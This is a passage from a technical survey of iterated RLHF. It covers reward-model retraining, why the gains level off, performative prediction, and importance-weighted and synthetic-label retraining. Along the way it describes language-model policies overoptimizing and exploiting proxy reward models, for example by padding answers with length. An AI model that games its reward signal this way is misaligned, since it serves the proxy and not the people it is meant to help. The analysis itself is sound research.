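The weights s₁ are those of the SFT policy. Applying the rule three times gives the starting point for round four:

s₄ = (1 − η)³s₁ + η(1 − η)²e₁ + η(1 − η)e₂ + ηe₃

With η = 0.5, for example, the starting point is one eighth SFT policy, one eighth round-one policy, one quarter round-two policy and one half round-three policy. Interpolation keeps part of every earlier round's training but gives more weight to recent rounds. The interpolated policy is an ordinary network of the same size. Interpolation usually works because all the policies descend from the same SFT policy and their weights remain fairly similar.

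In the comparison of starting points, policies that continued from their predecessors overoptimized in rounds one and two, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Policies that used the same method of sampling comparisons but restarted from the SFT policy improved in every round. These results contradict the paper's statement elsewhere that the final round was the best for every method.

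Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses became less varied over long optimization. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy still produces. If a policy almost always gives one kind of bad answer, a reward model that scores good answers correctly will rarely have one to score. By the end of round four, the continuing policies had also trained for 24,000 PPO steps, compared with 6,000 for a policy restarted at the beginning of that round.

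Interpolation raised the average gold score steadily from round to round, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover, and the average stayed below that of the restarted policies. Each later round started at a large KL distance from the SFT policy, and the penalty applied to movement from that new starting point. Larger reward models improved interpolation's results a lot. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match or overtake restarting after more rounds, but they did not run enough rounds to test this.

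An overoptimized policy can improve if its new reward model is good enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, a follow-up to *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They started with 1.7-billion-parameter policies that had trained for about 650 steps against a proxy reward model built from 3,000 comparisons. By then the proxy overrated the policies' responses by about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers then either continued training with the same proxy or switched to one of three better reward models, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons.

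All three replacement reward models raised the gold score and reduced the original proxy's overrating within 30 steps, compared with a run whose reward model was unchanged. The one trained on 80,000 comparisons reduced the overrating most, and the three ranked in the same order at step 200. None of the policies had to restart from the SFT policy.

The replacement reward models all trained on comparisons of responses from SFT policies, not from the overoptimized ones. The experiment therefore doesn't measure retraining on fresh samples, but it helps put the failed recoveries in context. Wang and colleagues switched a policy that had stopped improving, but hadn't collapsed, to a reward model with about 7 or 27 times as much training data. Wolf and colleagues replaced one very small reward model with another trained on a set of the same size, after their policy had degraded far more. Continuing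 from the latest policy may be reasonable as long as training stops before its responses lose their variety.

### Limits of the small scale

The static baseline was unusually weak. Its reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues had found that proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. That threshold may not hold for other models and data, but a reward model trained on so few labels has plenty of room to improve in round two. A project that starts with tens of thousands of comparisons would probably lose less true quality with a static reward model, so retraining would have less to recover.

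The gains diminished after about three rounds of small batches, by which point the pooled reward model had trained on about 3,000 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons per round, the gains might level off after the same number of rounds, or earlier if the first batch taught the reward model most of what it could learn. The experiment used only one batch size, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

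The small size of the proxy reward models probably also inflates the benefit of retraining, because larger reward models overoptimize less in a single round. Even going from 70 million to 160 million parameters visibly raised gold scores. The policy's small size may matter less. Wolf and colleagues justify it by noting that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimization curve for Gao and colleagues, though both policies compared there were much larger than this one.

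A single gold model supplied every label and every measurement of quality, so any quirk the proxy and policy learned from its labels would count as recovered quality. A second gold model not used for labelling would help reveal this. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* averaged the scores of two gold models built on different model families and checked the result against language-model judges from another family. The judges agreed with the average on 85% to 86% of a test set of pairs. Wolf and colleagues had no comparable check, and no human readers compared the responses from round one with those from round four.

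### Larger experiments since

As of late 2026, no one appears to have replicated the experiment with a gold reward model and substantially larger policies and proxies. Two 2026 studies repeat parts of the procedure on a larger scale but measure other outcomes.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers retrained its reward models as new batches of human preferences arrived. Between the late September and late December 2024 versions, accuracy on a test set covering all batches rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for one type of chat data and from 57.3% to 65.0% for another type, interactive conversations. Each new batch mainly improved accuracy on comparisons from that same batch and did little for earlier ones. This supports pooling old and new batches, since new comparisons seem to add to the old ones more than they replace them. Some of the increase is expected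 because the test set included batches collected after the September model was trained. Accuracy on preference pairs also doesn't measure how much better the resulting policies were.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) followed the procedure of Wolf and colleagues more closely, to see whether retraining would stop RLHF from amplifying an unwanted bias in a model's responses. In each round, the best policy so far wrote four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked them. The study then added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the whole set, and restarted policy training from the initial model.

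In round one, the bias spread toward all of the policy's responses. It grew about as fast in rounds two and three and more slowly in round four, and retraining largely suppressed it only in round five, the last round. The paper attributes the change to a falling share of biased examples in the preference data. Pooling may have slowed this change, because the biased comparisons from the early rounds stayed in the training set until newer ones outnumbered them. The policies with less bias also gained less in win rate.

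These results don't contradict the plateau that Wolf and colleagues observed, because GPT-4.1's rankings are not a gold score and a single bias is a narrower target than overall quality. But they suggest that average quality is a poor guide to when a particular flaw will disappear. Retraining began to reduce the bias only after round three, so anyone who stopped there would have missed the improvement.

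## Why each further round adds less

Gao and colleagues predicted in 2022 that each extra round of retraining would bring a smaller gain, and Wolf and colleagues later observed this. But the prediction was for a policy that continues from one round to the next, and the clearest plateau appeared with policies that restarted from the SFT policy, so the prediction doesn't explain it. Another explanation treats the reward model as a forecast that influences the outcome it is meant to predict. This explanation fits the retraining procedure better, but its mathematical conditions don't hold for language models.

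### The k-round formula

Start from the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the gold score follows the same curve from its beginning every time. One round then adds

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = (d/k)(α − β log d + β log k)

and k rounds add k times as much:

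Rₖ(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Gao and colleagues give this formula in a short passage on iterated RLHF. k rounds gain βd log k over a static reward model. Round k + 1 adds βd log((k + 1)/k), which shrinks as k grows.

With the invented values α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 20, one round reaches a gold score of about 8.0, two rounds 10.8, three 12.4 and four 13.6, so the gains are 2.8, 1.6 and 1.2. Other values would change the size of the gains but not their ratios. The third round always adds 58% as much as the second, and the fourth adds 42% as much as the second. The total gain never levels off, however. Sixteen rounds improve on the static model by twice as much as four rounds do, because log 16 is twice log 4.

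Retraining helps because the gold score rises fastest at the start of a round, and each retraining puts the policy back on that steep part of the curve. It therefore helps even before the static run starts to overoptimize, which in this example would happen only at a distance of about 55.

The gains shrink only because the total distance is fixed, so adding rounds makes each one shorter. If every round could run to its own peak, each would add the same amount. In the example, one round would peak at 10.9, two at 21.8 and three at 32.8.

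The formula also fails when the rounds are very short. With 20 rounds in the example, each covers a distance of 1, and the total is exactly αd = 20. That is the score the policy would reach if β were zero and the gold score rose in a straight line. The total should never exceed it, but the formula gives 22.8 for 40 rounds. This happens because each round restarts at the origin of the curve, where the slope is infinite, so the formula overstates the gain from very short rounds. Gao and colleagues warn that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

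They also tried a curve with a finite slope at the origin, d(α − β log(1 + d)), but rejected it because it extrapolated substantially worse. With the same invented values, this curve gives 7.8, 10.4, 11.9 and 12.8 for one to four rounds and stays below 20 for any number of rounds. The original curve's infinite slope therefore makes little difference when comparing two, three or four rounds.

### Whether the premises hold

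The assumption that distances add up rests on how KL grew in single runs. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so distance, measured as the square root of KL, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. But each of those runs used only one reward model. A retrained reward model may send the policy in a new direction or partway back, for example by penalizing the long answers that its predecessor rewarded. If KL behaves like a squared distance, two moves of 10 at right angles leave the policy about 14 from the SFT policy, whereas adding the distances would give 20. Distance also stops growing in proportion to the steps under a strong KL penalty, because KL then levels off during training.

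α and β are less likely to stay the same from round to round. When developers pool comparisons, later reward models train on more data and should have better coefficients than the first one. But a policy that has already improved may have less left to gain. Gao and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization against the same reward model.

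A small decline in α would flatten the curve. If α fell by 0.1 with each retraining in the example above, the score would be 8.0 after one round, 9.8 after two, 10.4 after three and 10.6 after four, then fall slightly after a fifth. These numbers are also invented, but they look much more like a plateau after three rounds than the original ones.

The derivation also assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped, whereas the best-performing procedure that Wolf and colleagues measured restarts it from the SFT policy. After a restart, the policy covers the whole distance d against the newest reward model, and the earlier rounds contribute only the data they produced. If α and β haven't changed, the policy ends at d(α − β log d), which equals the static score, and the log k term disappears. Any improvement then has to come from better values of α and β, which the derivation holds constant.

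The policies that continued from round to round had the worst results in the same experiment. This doesn't refute the formula, because each of their rounds was as long as the first rather than a fraction of a fixed total. According to the formula, any round longer than e^(α/β) lowers the gold score, and repeating such a round lowers it again. This is at least consistent with policies that overoptimized early and never recovered, though the formula leaves out the loss of variety that Wolf and colleagues blame.

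### Which errors retraining removes

The extra term in the formula, βd log k, offsets part of the loss from β but does not change α. Gao and colleagues conclude that retraining reduces extremal Goodhart error but not regressional Goodhart error. These two categories come from Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of ways that optimizing a proxy can fail.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better players, so the method partly works, but the team will be worse than its height suggests because height is only part of what makes a good player. In extremal Goodhart, optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation holds. A scout who searched the whole world for the tallest people would find some whose height comes from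 a growth disorder and who have trouble running.

Fresh samples address extremal error directly, because labellers then compare the unfamiliar responses that cause it. Regressional error is already present among familiar responses, and sampling elsewhere doesn't remove it. *Embedded Agency* notes that a scout who judges players by height can correct for predictable disappointment by lowering the estimates for the tallest candidates, but this won't necessarily produce a better team, since the scout still knows only their height. Likewise, a reward model with noisy scores needs more information, and a new batch of the same size may not supply it. Gains would then shrink as retraining removed the extremal errors.

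This account is reasonable, but the formula is weak evidence for it. Gao and colleagues assume that α stays constant, so their result could not have shown that retraining changes it. In practice, pooling comparisons should also reduce regressional error by averaging out some of the noise.

Retraining might also help with causal Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues expect to look like regressional error in their experiments. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a policy may learn to pad its answers. Labellers would have no reason to prefer the padded answers in the next batch, so the new reward model could learn to ignore length.

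The gold score can also fall without responses becoming unfamiliar. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavy optimization depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If such errors are common enough (a long-tailed distribution), heavy optimization can harm the true goal, not just stop helping it. Most of the highest-scoring responses would then be ones the proxy had greatly overrated. Retraining could correct the scores of overrated responses in the new batch, but the new reward model might make equally large errors on others. If part of β comes from errors like these, retraining will recover less than Gao and colleagues predict.

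### Retraining until the reward model stops changing

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study models whose predictions affect the data they later train on. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower will default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF has the same structure, because each reward model shapes the policy that generates the next reward model's training data.

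Let φ stand for the reward model's parameters, D(φ) for the distribution of labelled responses from a policy trained against that reward model, and ℓ(z; φ) for the loss on one labelled example z. Retraining then means

φₜ₊₁ = the φ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; φ) over D(φₜ)

A reward model φ* is performatively stable if it minimizes the average loss over D(φ*), the data it induces. If developers trained a policy against φ*, labelled the policy's responses and retrained the reward model on them, they would get φ* again.

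Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. If the forecast is 0.5, the chance is 0.7, so the forecast is too low. Raising the forecast to 0.7 raises the chance to 0.75, and raising it to 0.75 raises the chance to 0.7625. Each correction is a quarter the size of the one before, and the forecast settles at about 0.767, where it matches the chance of heads.

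They prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth. A change in the parameters or in an example changes the gradient of the loss by at most λ times as much.
- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upward in every direction, with curvature of at least γ, so it has a single minimum.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. Changing the parameters by some amount shifts D(φ) by at most ε times that amount, and ε is less than γ/λ. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

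Convergence is then linear, which in this field means that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives this factor, which in the notation used here is ρ = ελ/γ. For the coin, ρ is 1/4.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A reward model could behave similarly if it favoured long answers so strongly that labellers preferred the shorter ones in the next batch, and the retrained model then favoured short answers just as strongly.

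Wolf and colleagues say that PPO generally violates the sensitivity condition, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a large change in the best policy. The size of the effect depends on the KL penalty. The theoretical best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x)e^(r(x, y)/β), where β here is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the SFT policy, and the reward model scores one of them 0.001 higher. At the experiment's setting of β = 0.0001, the best policy makes that response about 22,000 times as likely as the other. If retraining reverses the difference in scores, the odds reverse too. With β = 0.1, the same reversal would only move the response's share from 50.25% to 49.75%. PPO stops well short of the theoretical best policy, so real swings are smaller, but a weak penalty still makes them more likely.

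Strong convexity also fails, which Wolf and colleagues don't discuss. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Even for a linear reward model with a constant term, the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same when that constant changes, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. Gauthier and colleagues also assume strong convexity in their analysis of iterative RLHF, and they describe it as more crucial than their other assumptions.

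Without these conditions, retraining may still converge, but the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this is not guaranteed. Related work on reinforcement learning suggests that stronger regularization might help. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) proves that when a policy changes its own environment, including the rewards, repeatedly optimizing a regularized objective leads to a stable policy. However, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the sensitivity assumptions behind such results as strong, and notes that without them there may be no stable deterministic policy.

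Even a stable reward model may not be a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss on the data it induces. Perdomo and colleagues rule this out only when the data depend weakly enough on the model. This loss measures how well the reward model predicts preferences, not how good the policy's responses are. A reward model could predict preferences among mediocre responses very well, and retraining could then leave it unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining can also reinforce a reward model's errors.

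### Comparing the explanations with the plateau

The best-performing configuration trains the reward model on comparisons pooled from all rounds, so the newest batch makes up half of the training set in round two, a third in round three and a quarter in round four. Each retraining therefore tends to change the reward model less than the one before, whether or not it is near a stable point. The performative account leaves out this effect because it assumes that the data depend only on the newest reward model. That assumption holds, apart from randomness in training, if the policy restarts from the SFT policy and the reward model trains on the newest comparisons alone.

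Finite batches could also explain a plateau. Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that retraining with a limited number of labels per round reaches the neighbourhood of a stable point and stays there. Batches of 1,000 comparisons might leave the reward model moving around in a fairly large neighbourhood. If so, larger batches would raise the plateau, but more rounds would not.

A more optimistic possibility is that later rounds add less because there is little left to learn. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO with fresh labels in every round and no separate reward model. Each batch brings the policy closer to the best one, and the improved policy then produces more informative comparisons. If the batches are large enough, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. By contrast, a method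 limited to samples from the starting policy needs about 100 times as many comparisons, in the worst case, to cut its error tenfold.

The proof requires labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and a best policy that belongs to a simple family of linear models. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, some overoptimization remained after round four, so their plateau probably wasn't of this kind.

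The table compares how quickly the gains shrink under three explanations. In the k-round formula, each extra retraining divides the same total distance into one more round. The convergence row uses an invented factor of one half and assumes the gold score improves in step with the reward model. The last row applies the rule that Aouad and colleagues fitted to static reward models, adding 1,000 comparisons each time but no fresh samples.

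| Explanation | Second retraining, relative to the first | Third retraining, relative to the first | Total gain after 15 retrainings, relative to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-round formula | 58% | 42% | 2.0 times |
| Convergence, error halves each round | 50% | 25% | 1.1 times |
| More labels only | 56% | 39% | 1.9 times |

All three rows are broadly compatible with a fourth round that added much less than the second or third. Graphs from three retrainings are too little evidence to choose between them. The k-round formula and the growth in labels would be hard to tell apart even with many more rounds, because both would give roughly logarithmic gains.

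A proper test of the formula would carry the policy over from round to round, divide the same total number of PPO steps into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 rounds, and train every reward model on the same number of comparisons. If the formula is right, 16 rounds should improve on the static model by about twice as much as four. Fitting α and β separately in each round would show whether they stay constant. Gao and colleagues listed such checks as future work. Wolf and colleagues probably scored the policy often enough for a rough fit, but they don't report one.

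Changing the KL penalty would help to distinguish the formula from the performative account. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. If the formula explains the plateau, a stronger penalty would therefore shorten the distance d and reduce the benefit of retraining in proportion. If the plateau instead reflects convergence, a stronger penalty should make the data depend less on the reward model, and the reward models should settle in fewer rounds.

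Researchers could check whether successive reward models are converging by having them all score the same set of responses. Comparing the models' weights would reveal little, because each model starts with a new random final layer. Near a stable point, the disagreement between successive models' scores should fall by a roughly constant factor each round until it is no larger than the disagreement between two models trained on the same data with different random seeds. If the gold score levels off while successive models still disagree by more than that, the reward models are still changing but no longer improving, and the plateau has a cause other than convergence.

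## Fresh samples, more labels or a looser constraint: separating the causes

Runs that retrain the reward model usually differ from static ones in more than the samples, so a higher gold score alone doesn't show that fresh samples helped. Two studies retrained without new human labels, which helps separate the causes. One suggests that a looser KL constraint explains more of the improvement than people usually assume.

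### What changes along with the samples

Two fresh responses to the same prompt are often close in quality, so human labellers probably disagree more about which is better. Each label then gives the reward model less information, which biases the comparison against retraining on fresh samples. Simulations omit this disagreement if they always label the response with the higher gold-model score as preferred.

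Extra labels favour the retrained run, because policies overoptimize less against reward models trained on more comparisons. This bias is probably worst when the static reward model was trained on only a small first batch.

Moving the KL penalty's reference from the SFT policy to the latest policy loosens the constraint. The formula for the theoretical best policy, which is proportional to π₀(y | x)e^(r(x, y)/β) in the first round, shows by how much. If the second round keeps the same reward model but measures the penalty from that policy, the new best policy is proportional to

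π₀(y | x)e^(r(x, y)/β) · e^(r(x, y)/β) = π₀(y | x)e^(2r(x, y)/β)

A single round with penalty β/2 would have the same result as two rounds with penalty β, and m rounds correspond to a penalty of β/m. The match is approximate because PPO stops short of the theoretical best policy. A looser constraint helps the retrained run if the static run stopped before its true reward peaked, and hurts it if the static run was already past that peak.

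The constraint can also loosen while β and the reference stay the same. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a retrained reward model with a wider spread of scores lets the policy move further from the reference.

The number of optimization steps can bias the comparison towards retraining whether the static run is short or long. A short static run has less time to improve than the retrained run. A static run with as many steps as all the retraining rounds combined may continue far past its peak, and its final gold score would then understate what the static reward model could have achieved. A fair comparison therefore also reports the static run's peak gold score.

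Resetting the optimizer and the value function could make retraining look better or worse. A reset discards estimates based on the old reward model, and some work on reinforcement learning suggests it also helps a network keep learning. But the new value function is inaccurate at first. Ackermann and colleagues found that its error stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 training samples, and that retraining the reward model every 10,000 samples worked much worse than every 100,000. An experiment with short rounds could therefore make retraining look bad for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

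Selecting the best checkpoint biases a comparison toward the method with more checkpoints to choose from. Suppose an experimenter picks the best of four retraining rounds by gold-judged win rate and compares it with a single static run. If the four policies are equally good and their measured win rates have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the best will score about 2.8 points above their average by chance.

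### The four-round simulation

Wolf and colleagues avoided most of these problems in the configurations where they restarted the policy each round. Every round used the same starting policy, KL reference and number of PPO steps. They reported whole curves of gold score against KL distance, so they didn't have to choose a checkpoint.

The number of labels is the exception. With pooled data, the round-four reward model trains on about 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. A static reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of SFT responses might also have done much better than the round-one model, but the study doesn't include one. The pooled reward model also trained for four times as many steps, but that probably matters less, because extra passes over the same comparisons didn't help in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

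The better evidence for fresh samples comes from a reward model trained on comparisons drawn from all four rounds, but only as many as in round one. The policy trained against it also avoided round one's collapse. The KL reference and the number of steps were the same as in round one, so fresh samples are the most likely reason for the improvement.

By round four, the simulated project had collected 4,000 labels, although this reward model trained on only 1,000 of them. The earlier labels still contributed because they had shaped the policies that generated the later responses. The result therefore doesn't mean that a developer who can afford only 1,000 labels in total should split them into four batches.

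The equal-sized sample's lead over round one measures the effect of fresh samples, and pooling's further lead measures the effect of extra labels, only if the two effects are additive. Suppose that 4,000 comparisons of SFT responses would also have prevented the collapse. Then either change would have been enough by itself, but this calculation would attribute the whole improvement to fresh samples merely because they came first in the subtraction.

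### Retraining on old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model without collecting new responses or labels. They used importance weighting on the original comparisons of SFT responses, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy would be more likely to produce.

The aim is to minimize the reward model's average loss on pairs from the current policy π, using only pairs from the SFT policy π₀. If the current policy would produce a labelled pair three times as often as the SFT policy did, the pair should count three times. The weight is therefore the ratio of the pair's probability under the two policies. That probability is the chance of drawing the prompt, times the chance of each response, times the chance that a labeller gives this label:

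w = [P(x) π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) P(label | x, y₁, y₂)] / [P(x) π₀(y₁ | x) π₀(y₂ | x) P(label | x, y₁, y₂)]

Both policies receive the same prompts, and a labeller's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. Those terms cancel:

w = [π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] × [π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. With unlimited data, minimizing the weighted loss gives the reward model that best fits preferences on the current policy's responses.

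With limited data, weights can't make up for responses that the SFT policy never generated. Weighting also makes training less stable, because a few pairs can dominate. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess loss that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

In their language-model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 278,496 pairs, so the static reward model had far more data than the one in the four-round simulation. They trained the policy in stages of 100,000 generated responses. Between stages, they retrained the reward model with new weights, moved the KL reference to the latest policy, and reset the optimizer and value function. A two-stage run therefore includes one retraining, and a three-stage run includes two.

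On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a Pythia policy with 1 billion parameters trained by ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to the gold model. Its win rate was 71.4% after one retraining of the reward model and 73.6% after two. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7, 2.9 and 1.7 points. The gain of 8.5 points from the first retraining is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The further gain of 2.2 points from the second is only about one standard error.

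Single runs with three other summarization policies gained between 9 and 28 points from three stages. The 28-point gain is partly due to a weak baseline, because the static PPO run there scored 17 points below DPO. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the summarization win rate still rose from 57.0% to 62.9% and then 70.4%, so a quirk of the gold model is unlikely to explain the gains.

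Longer training doesn't explain the main result either. The static PPO run generated 300,000 responses, as many as the three-stage run and more than the two-stage run.

### How much the KL reference explains

Ackermann and colleagues checked some of their other changes separately, using a single seed with the 1-billion-parameter policy:

| Run | Reward model | KL reference | Resets | Win rate | Mean gold score |
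|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Static | SFT policy | No | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with resets | Static | SFT policy | Yes | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with moved reference | Static | Latest stage's policy | No | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Two stages | Retrained once | Latest stage's policy | Yes | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Three stages | Retrained twice | Latest stage's policy | Yes | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the reference without changing the reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points. That is 88% of the gain from two stages and 65% of the gain from three. The shares are similar for gold scores, at 86% and 68%. Ackermann and colleagues point out that ProRL, a method published around the same time, also moves the reference and calls this step "reference resets".

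The further gain from retraining depends on which runs are compared. The two-stage run finished 1.1 points above the moved-reference run, and the three-stage run finished 4.2 points above it. The moved-reference run's length isn't reported, but if it generated 300,000 responses, as ordinary PPO did, the three-stage run is the fairer comparison.

Either difference could be noise. Going by the three-seed results, the difference between two unrelated single runs has a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points, so 1.1 points is well within one standard deviation and 4.2 points is only slightly outside it. The 7.9 points from moving the reference are about two standard deviations, so even this effect needs to be tested with more seeds.

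This may overstate the noise, since runs that share an SFT policy and a set of preference data should vary together. In another set of single runs with a Pythia policy of the same size, static PPO reached 64.4% instead of 59.6%, but two stages added a similar amount, 10.0 points compared with 9.0.

A separate test varied the penalty's strength in ordinary PPO. Weakening it from β = 0.05 to 0.03 improved the gold score, but no setting matched the staged method, either at its best or at a given KL distance. The comparison favored the static reward model, because the staged method kept the default β = 0.05 without tuning. This is the study's best argument that a looser constraint doesn't fully explain the staged method's advantage. But the test used a single seed and kept the SFT policy as the reference throughout. A stronger version would tune β for the moved-reference run and compare that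 with the staged method.

### Nearly uniform weights

The weights themselves may have contributed very little. The probability of a long response is a product of many token probabilities, so raw weights can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Ackermann and colleagues raise each weight to the power of 0.001, which brings them much closer together.

If the raw weights of two pairs differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, flattening reduces that factor to e^0.1, so one pair counts about 11% more than the other. For one pair to count twice as much, its raw weight would have to be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large, or about 10³⁰¹. A further adjustment replaces the SFT policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% SFT policy and 10% current policy. This caps the ratio at 10 before flattening and about 1.0023 (10^0.001) afterwards, so no pair can count more than about 0.23% above one that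 both policies are equally likely to produce. The method can still reduce the weight of pairs that the current policy has become unlikely to write, but only gradually.

Ackermann and colleagues justify the exponent by saying that, for chatbot responses of 106 tokens, it roughly amounts to taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. A pair of such responses has 212 tokens, so the exponent for a geometric mean would be 1/212, or 0.0047. Their exponent is about five times smaller.

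They also tried larger exponents, in single two-stage runs without the mixture. The middle column applies each exponent to the same two pairs as above:

| Exponent | How many times as much one pair counts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

Every exponent beat ordinary PPO, which reached 64.4% in this comparison. But if the weights caused the improvement, the win rate should depend on how strongly the method applies them, and it shows no trend. The 4.3-point drop between exponents of 0.001 and 0.003 also suggests that single runs vary by several points even when their settings are nearly the same.

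An exponent of 0 would give every pair the same weight, and it is the obvious control. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes it. Without it, a simpler explanation remains open. The retrained reward model may be little more than a second copy of the first one, trained on the same comparisons with a different random initialization. Moving the reference would then have a useful side effect. If the first stage optimizes r₁ and the second optimizes r₂, the theoretical best policy after both is proportional to

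π₀(y | x)e^((r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y))/β)

This is also the best policy for the average of the two reward models with half the penalty. Averaging cancels some of the errors the two models don't share, so the policy could improve even if neither model fits the policy's current responses any better.

The language-model experiments mostly test parts of the procedure other than importance weighting, so they don't count against it in principle. Ackermann and colleagues' toy problem, in which a policy picks points on a plane, supports the theory. They used the raw weights there, and retraining restored the reward model's accuracy around the current policy. The policy came close to the best possible one within three stages.

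The appendix also extends the single-seed summarization run to five stages. The win rate rose from 59.7% for PPO to 68.6%, 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% for two to five stages, so the four retrainings added 8.9, 3.1, 2.7 and 0.5 points. Wolf and colleagues also saw gains shrink and then nearly stop, but here the retraining used no newly sampled or labelled responses. A plateau like this is therefore not evidence that fresh samples have worked. There was no matching five-stage run with a static reward model and a moving reference, which might have produced the same pattern.

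### Fresh samples with synthetic labels

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, used fresh samples but no new human labels. They trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way, retrained the reward model using the policy's own responses, and trained a second policy against the retrained model. The second policy started from the SFT policy and kept it as the KL reference, so a moving reference can't explain their results.

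The better variant creates synthetic preferences. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt, and a separate language model groups them by meaning. If the largest group holds at least half of the responses, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response, and a random response from another group becomes the rejected one. This assumes that the answer a policy gives most often is probably the best. The other variant instead trains the reward model to represent two responses to the same prompt similarly, on the theory that what they share is what matters for the task.

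With 7-billion-parameter models, PPO had a win rate on AlpacaFarm of 46.8% with simulated judges and 55.1% with human judges. The variant without synthetic preferences reached 49.1% and 56.5%, and the variant with them reached 50.2% and 57.4%. On two smaller benchmarks, LLMBar and Vicuna, synthetic preferences added 3 and 5 points.

These differences are small for the size of the tests. AlpacaFarm has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Vicuna has 80 prompts, so a 5-point difference there amounts to four prompts. The results consistently show improvement, but Lang and colleagues took the AlpacaFarm scores for PPO from the benchmark's original paper instead of running PPO again, so small differences in training could account for part of the difference on that benchmark.

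The synthetic labels were also poor, agreeing with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another test, Lang and colleagues had the old reward model label pairs of fresh responses, which adds no new information about what people prefer. Agreement was 56%, and the policy still reached 48.9%, 2.1 points above PPO. If that difference is real, some of the benefit came from something other than better knowledge of human preferences.

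Length is one possible cause. The preferred responses in the synthetic pairs averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the reward model could learn to favour longer answers. Lang and colleagues note that the resulting policy gave longer answers, which judges who like longer answers would count as an improvement.

The method did worse when Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented it. On summarization with the 1-billion-parameter policy, it averaged 57.1% over three seeds, compared with 62.9% for PPO. With a Qwen policy, it also scored lower than PPO on both summarization (72.8% against 80.5%) and the chatbot task (60.8% against 66.1%). It scored higher than PPO only on the chatbot task with the small Pythia policy (23.6% against 21.3%).

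Noise and differences in implementation make this failure to replicate hard to interpret. The three summarization seeds had a standard deviation of 9.7 points, so their average was only about one standard error below PPO's. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version because they found no public code, although the abstract by Lang and colleagues links to some. They accepted a largest group of four responses instead of five, and they describe sampling the preferred response from that group but don't mention choosing the highest scorer. On summarization, their version also trained on 200,000 responses, against 300,000 for PPO.

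Still, the weaker results are not surprising, because labels based on agreement favour whatever the policy already does most often. If most of the policy's responses exploit the reward model in the same way, the largest group will usually contain the exploit, and the method will label it as preferred. Correcting this error requires a judge who can recognize it.

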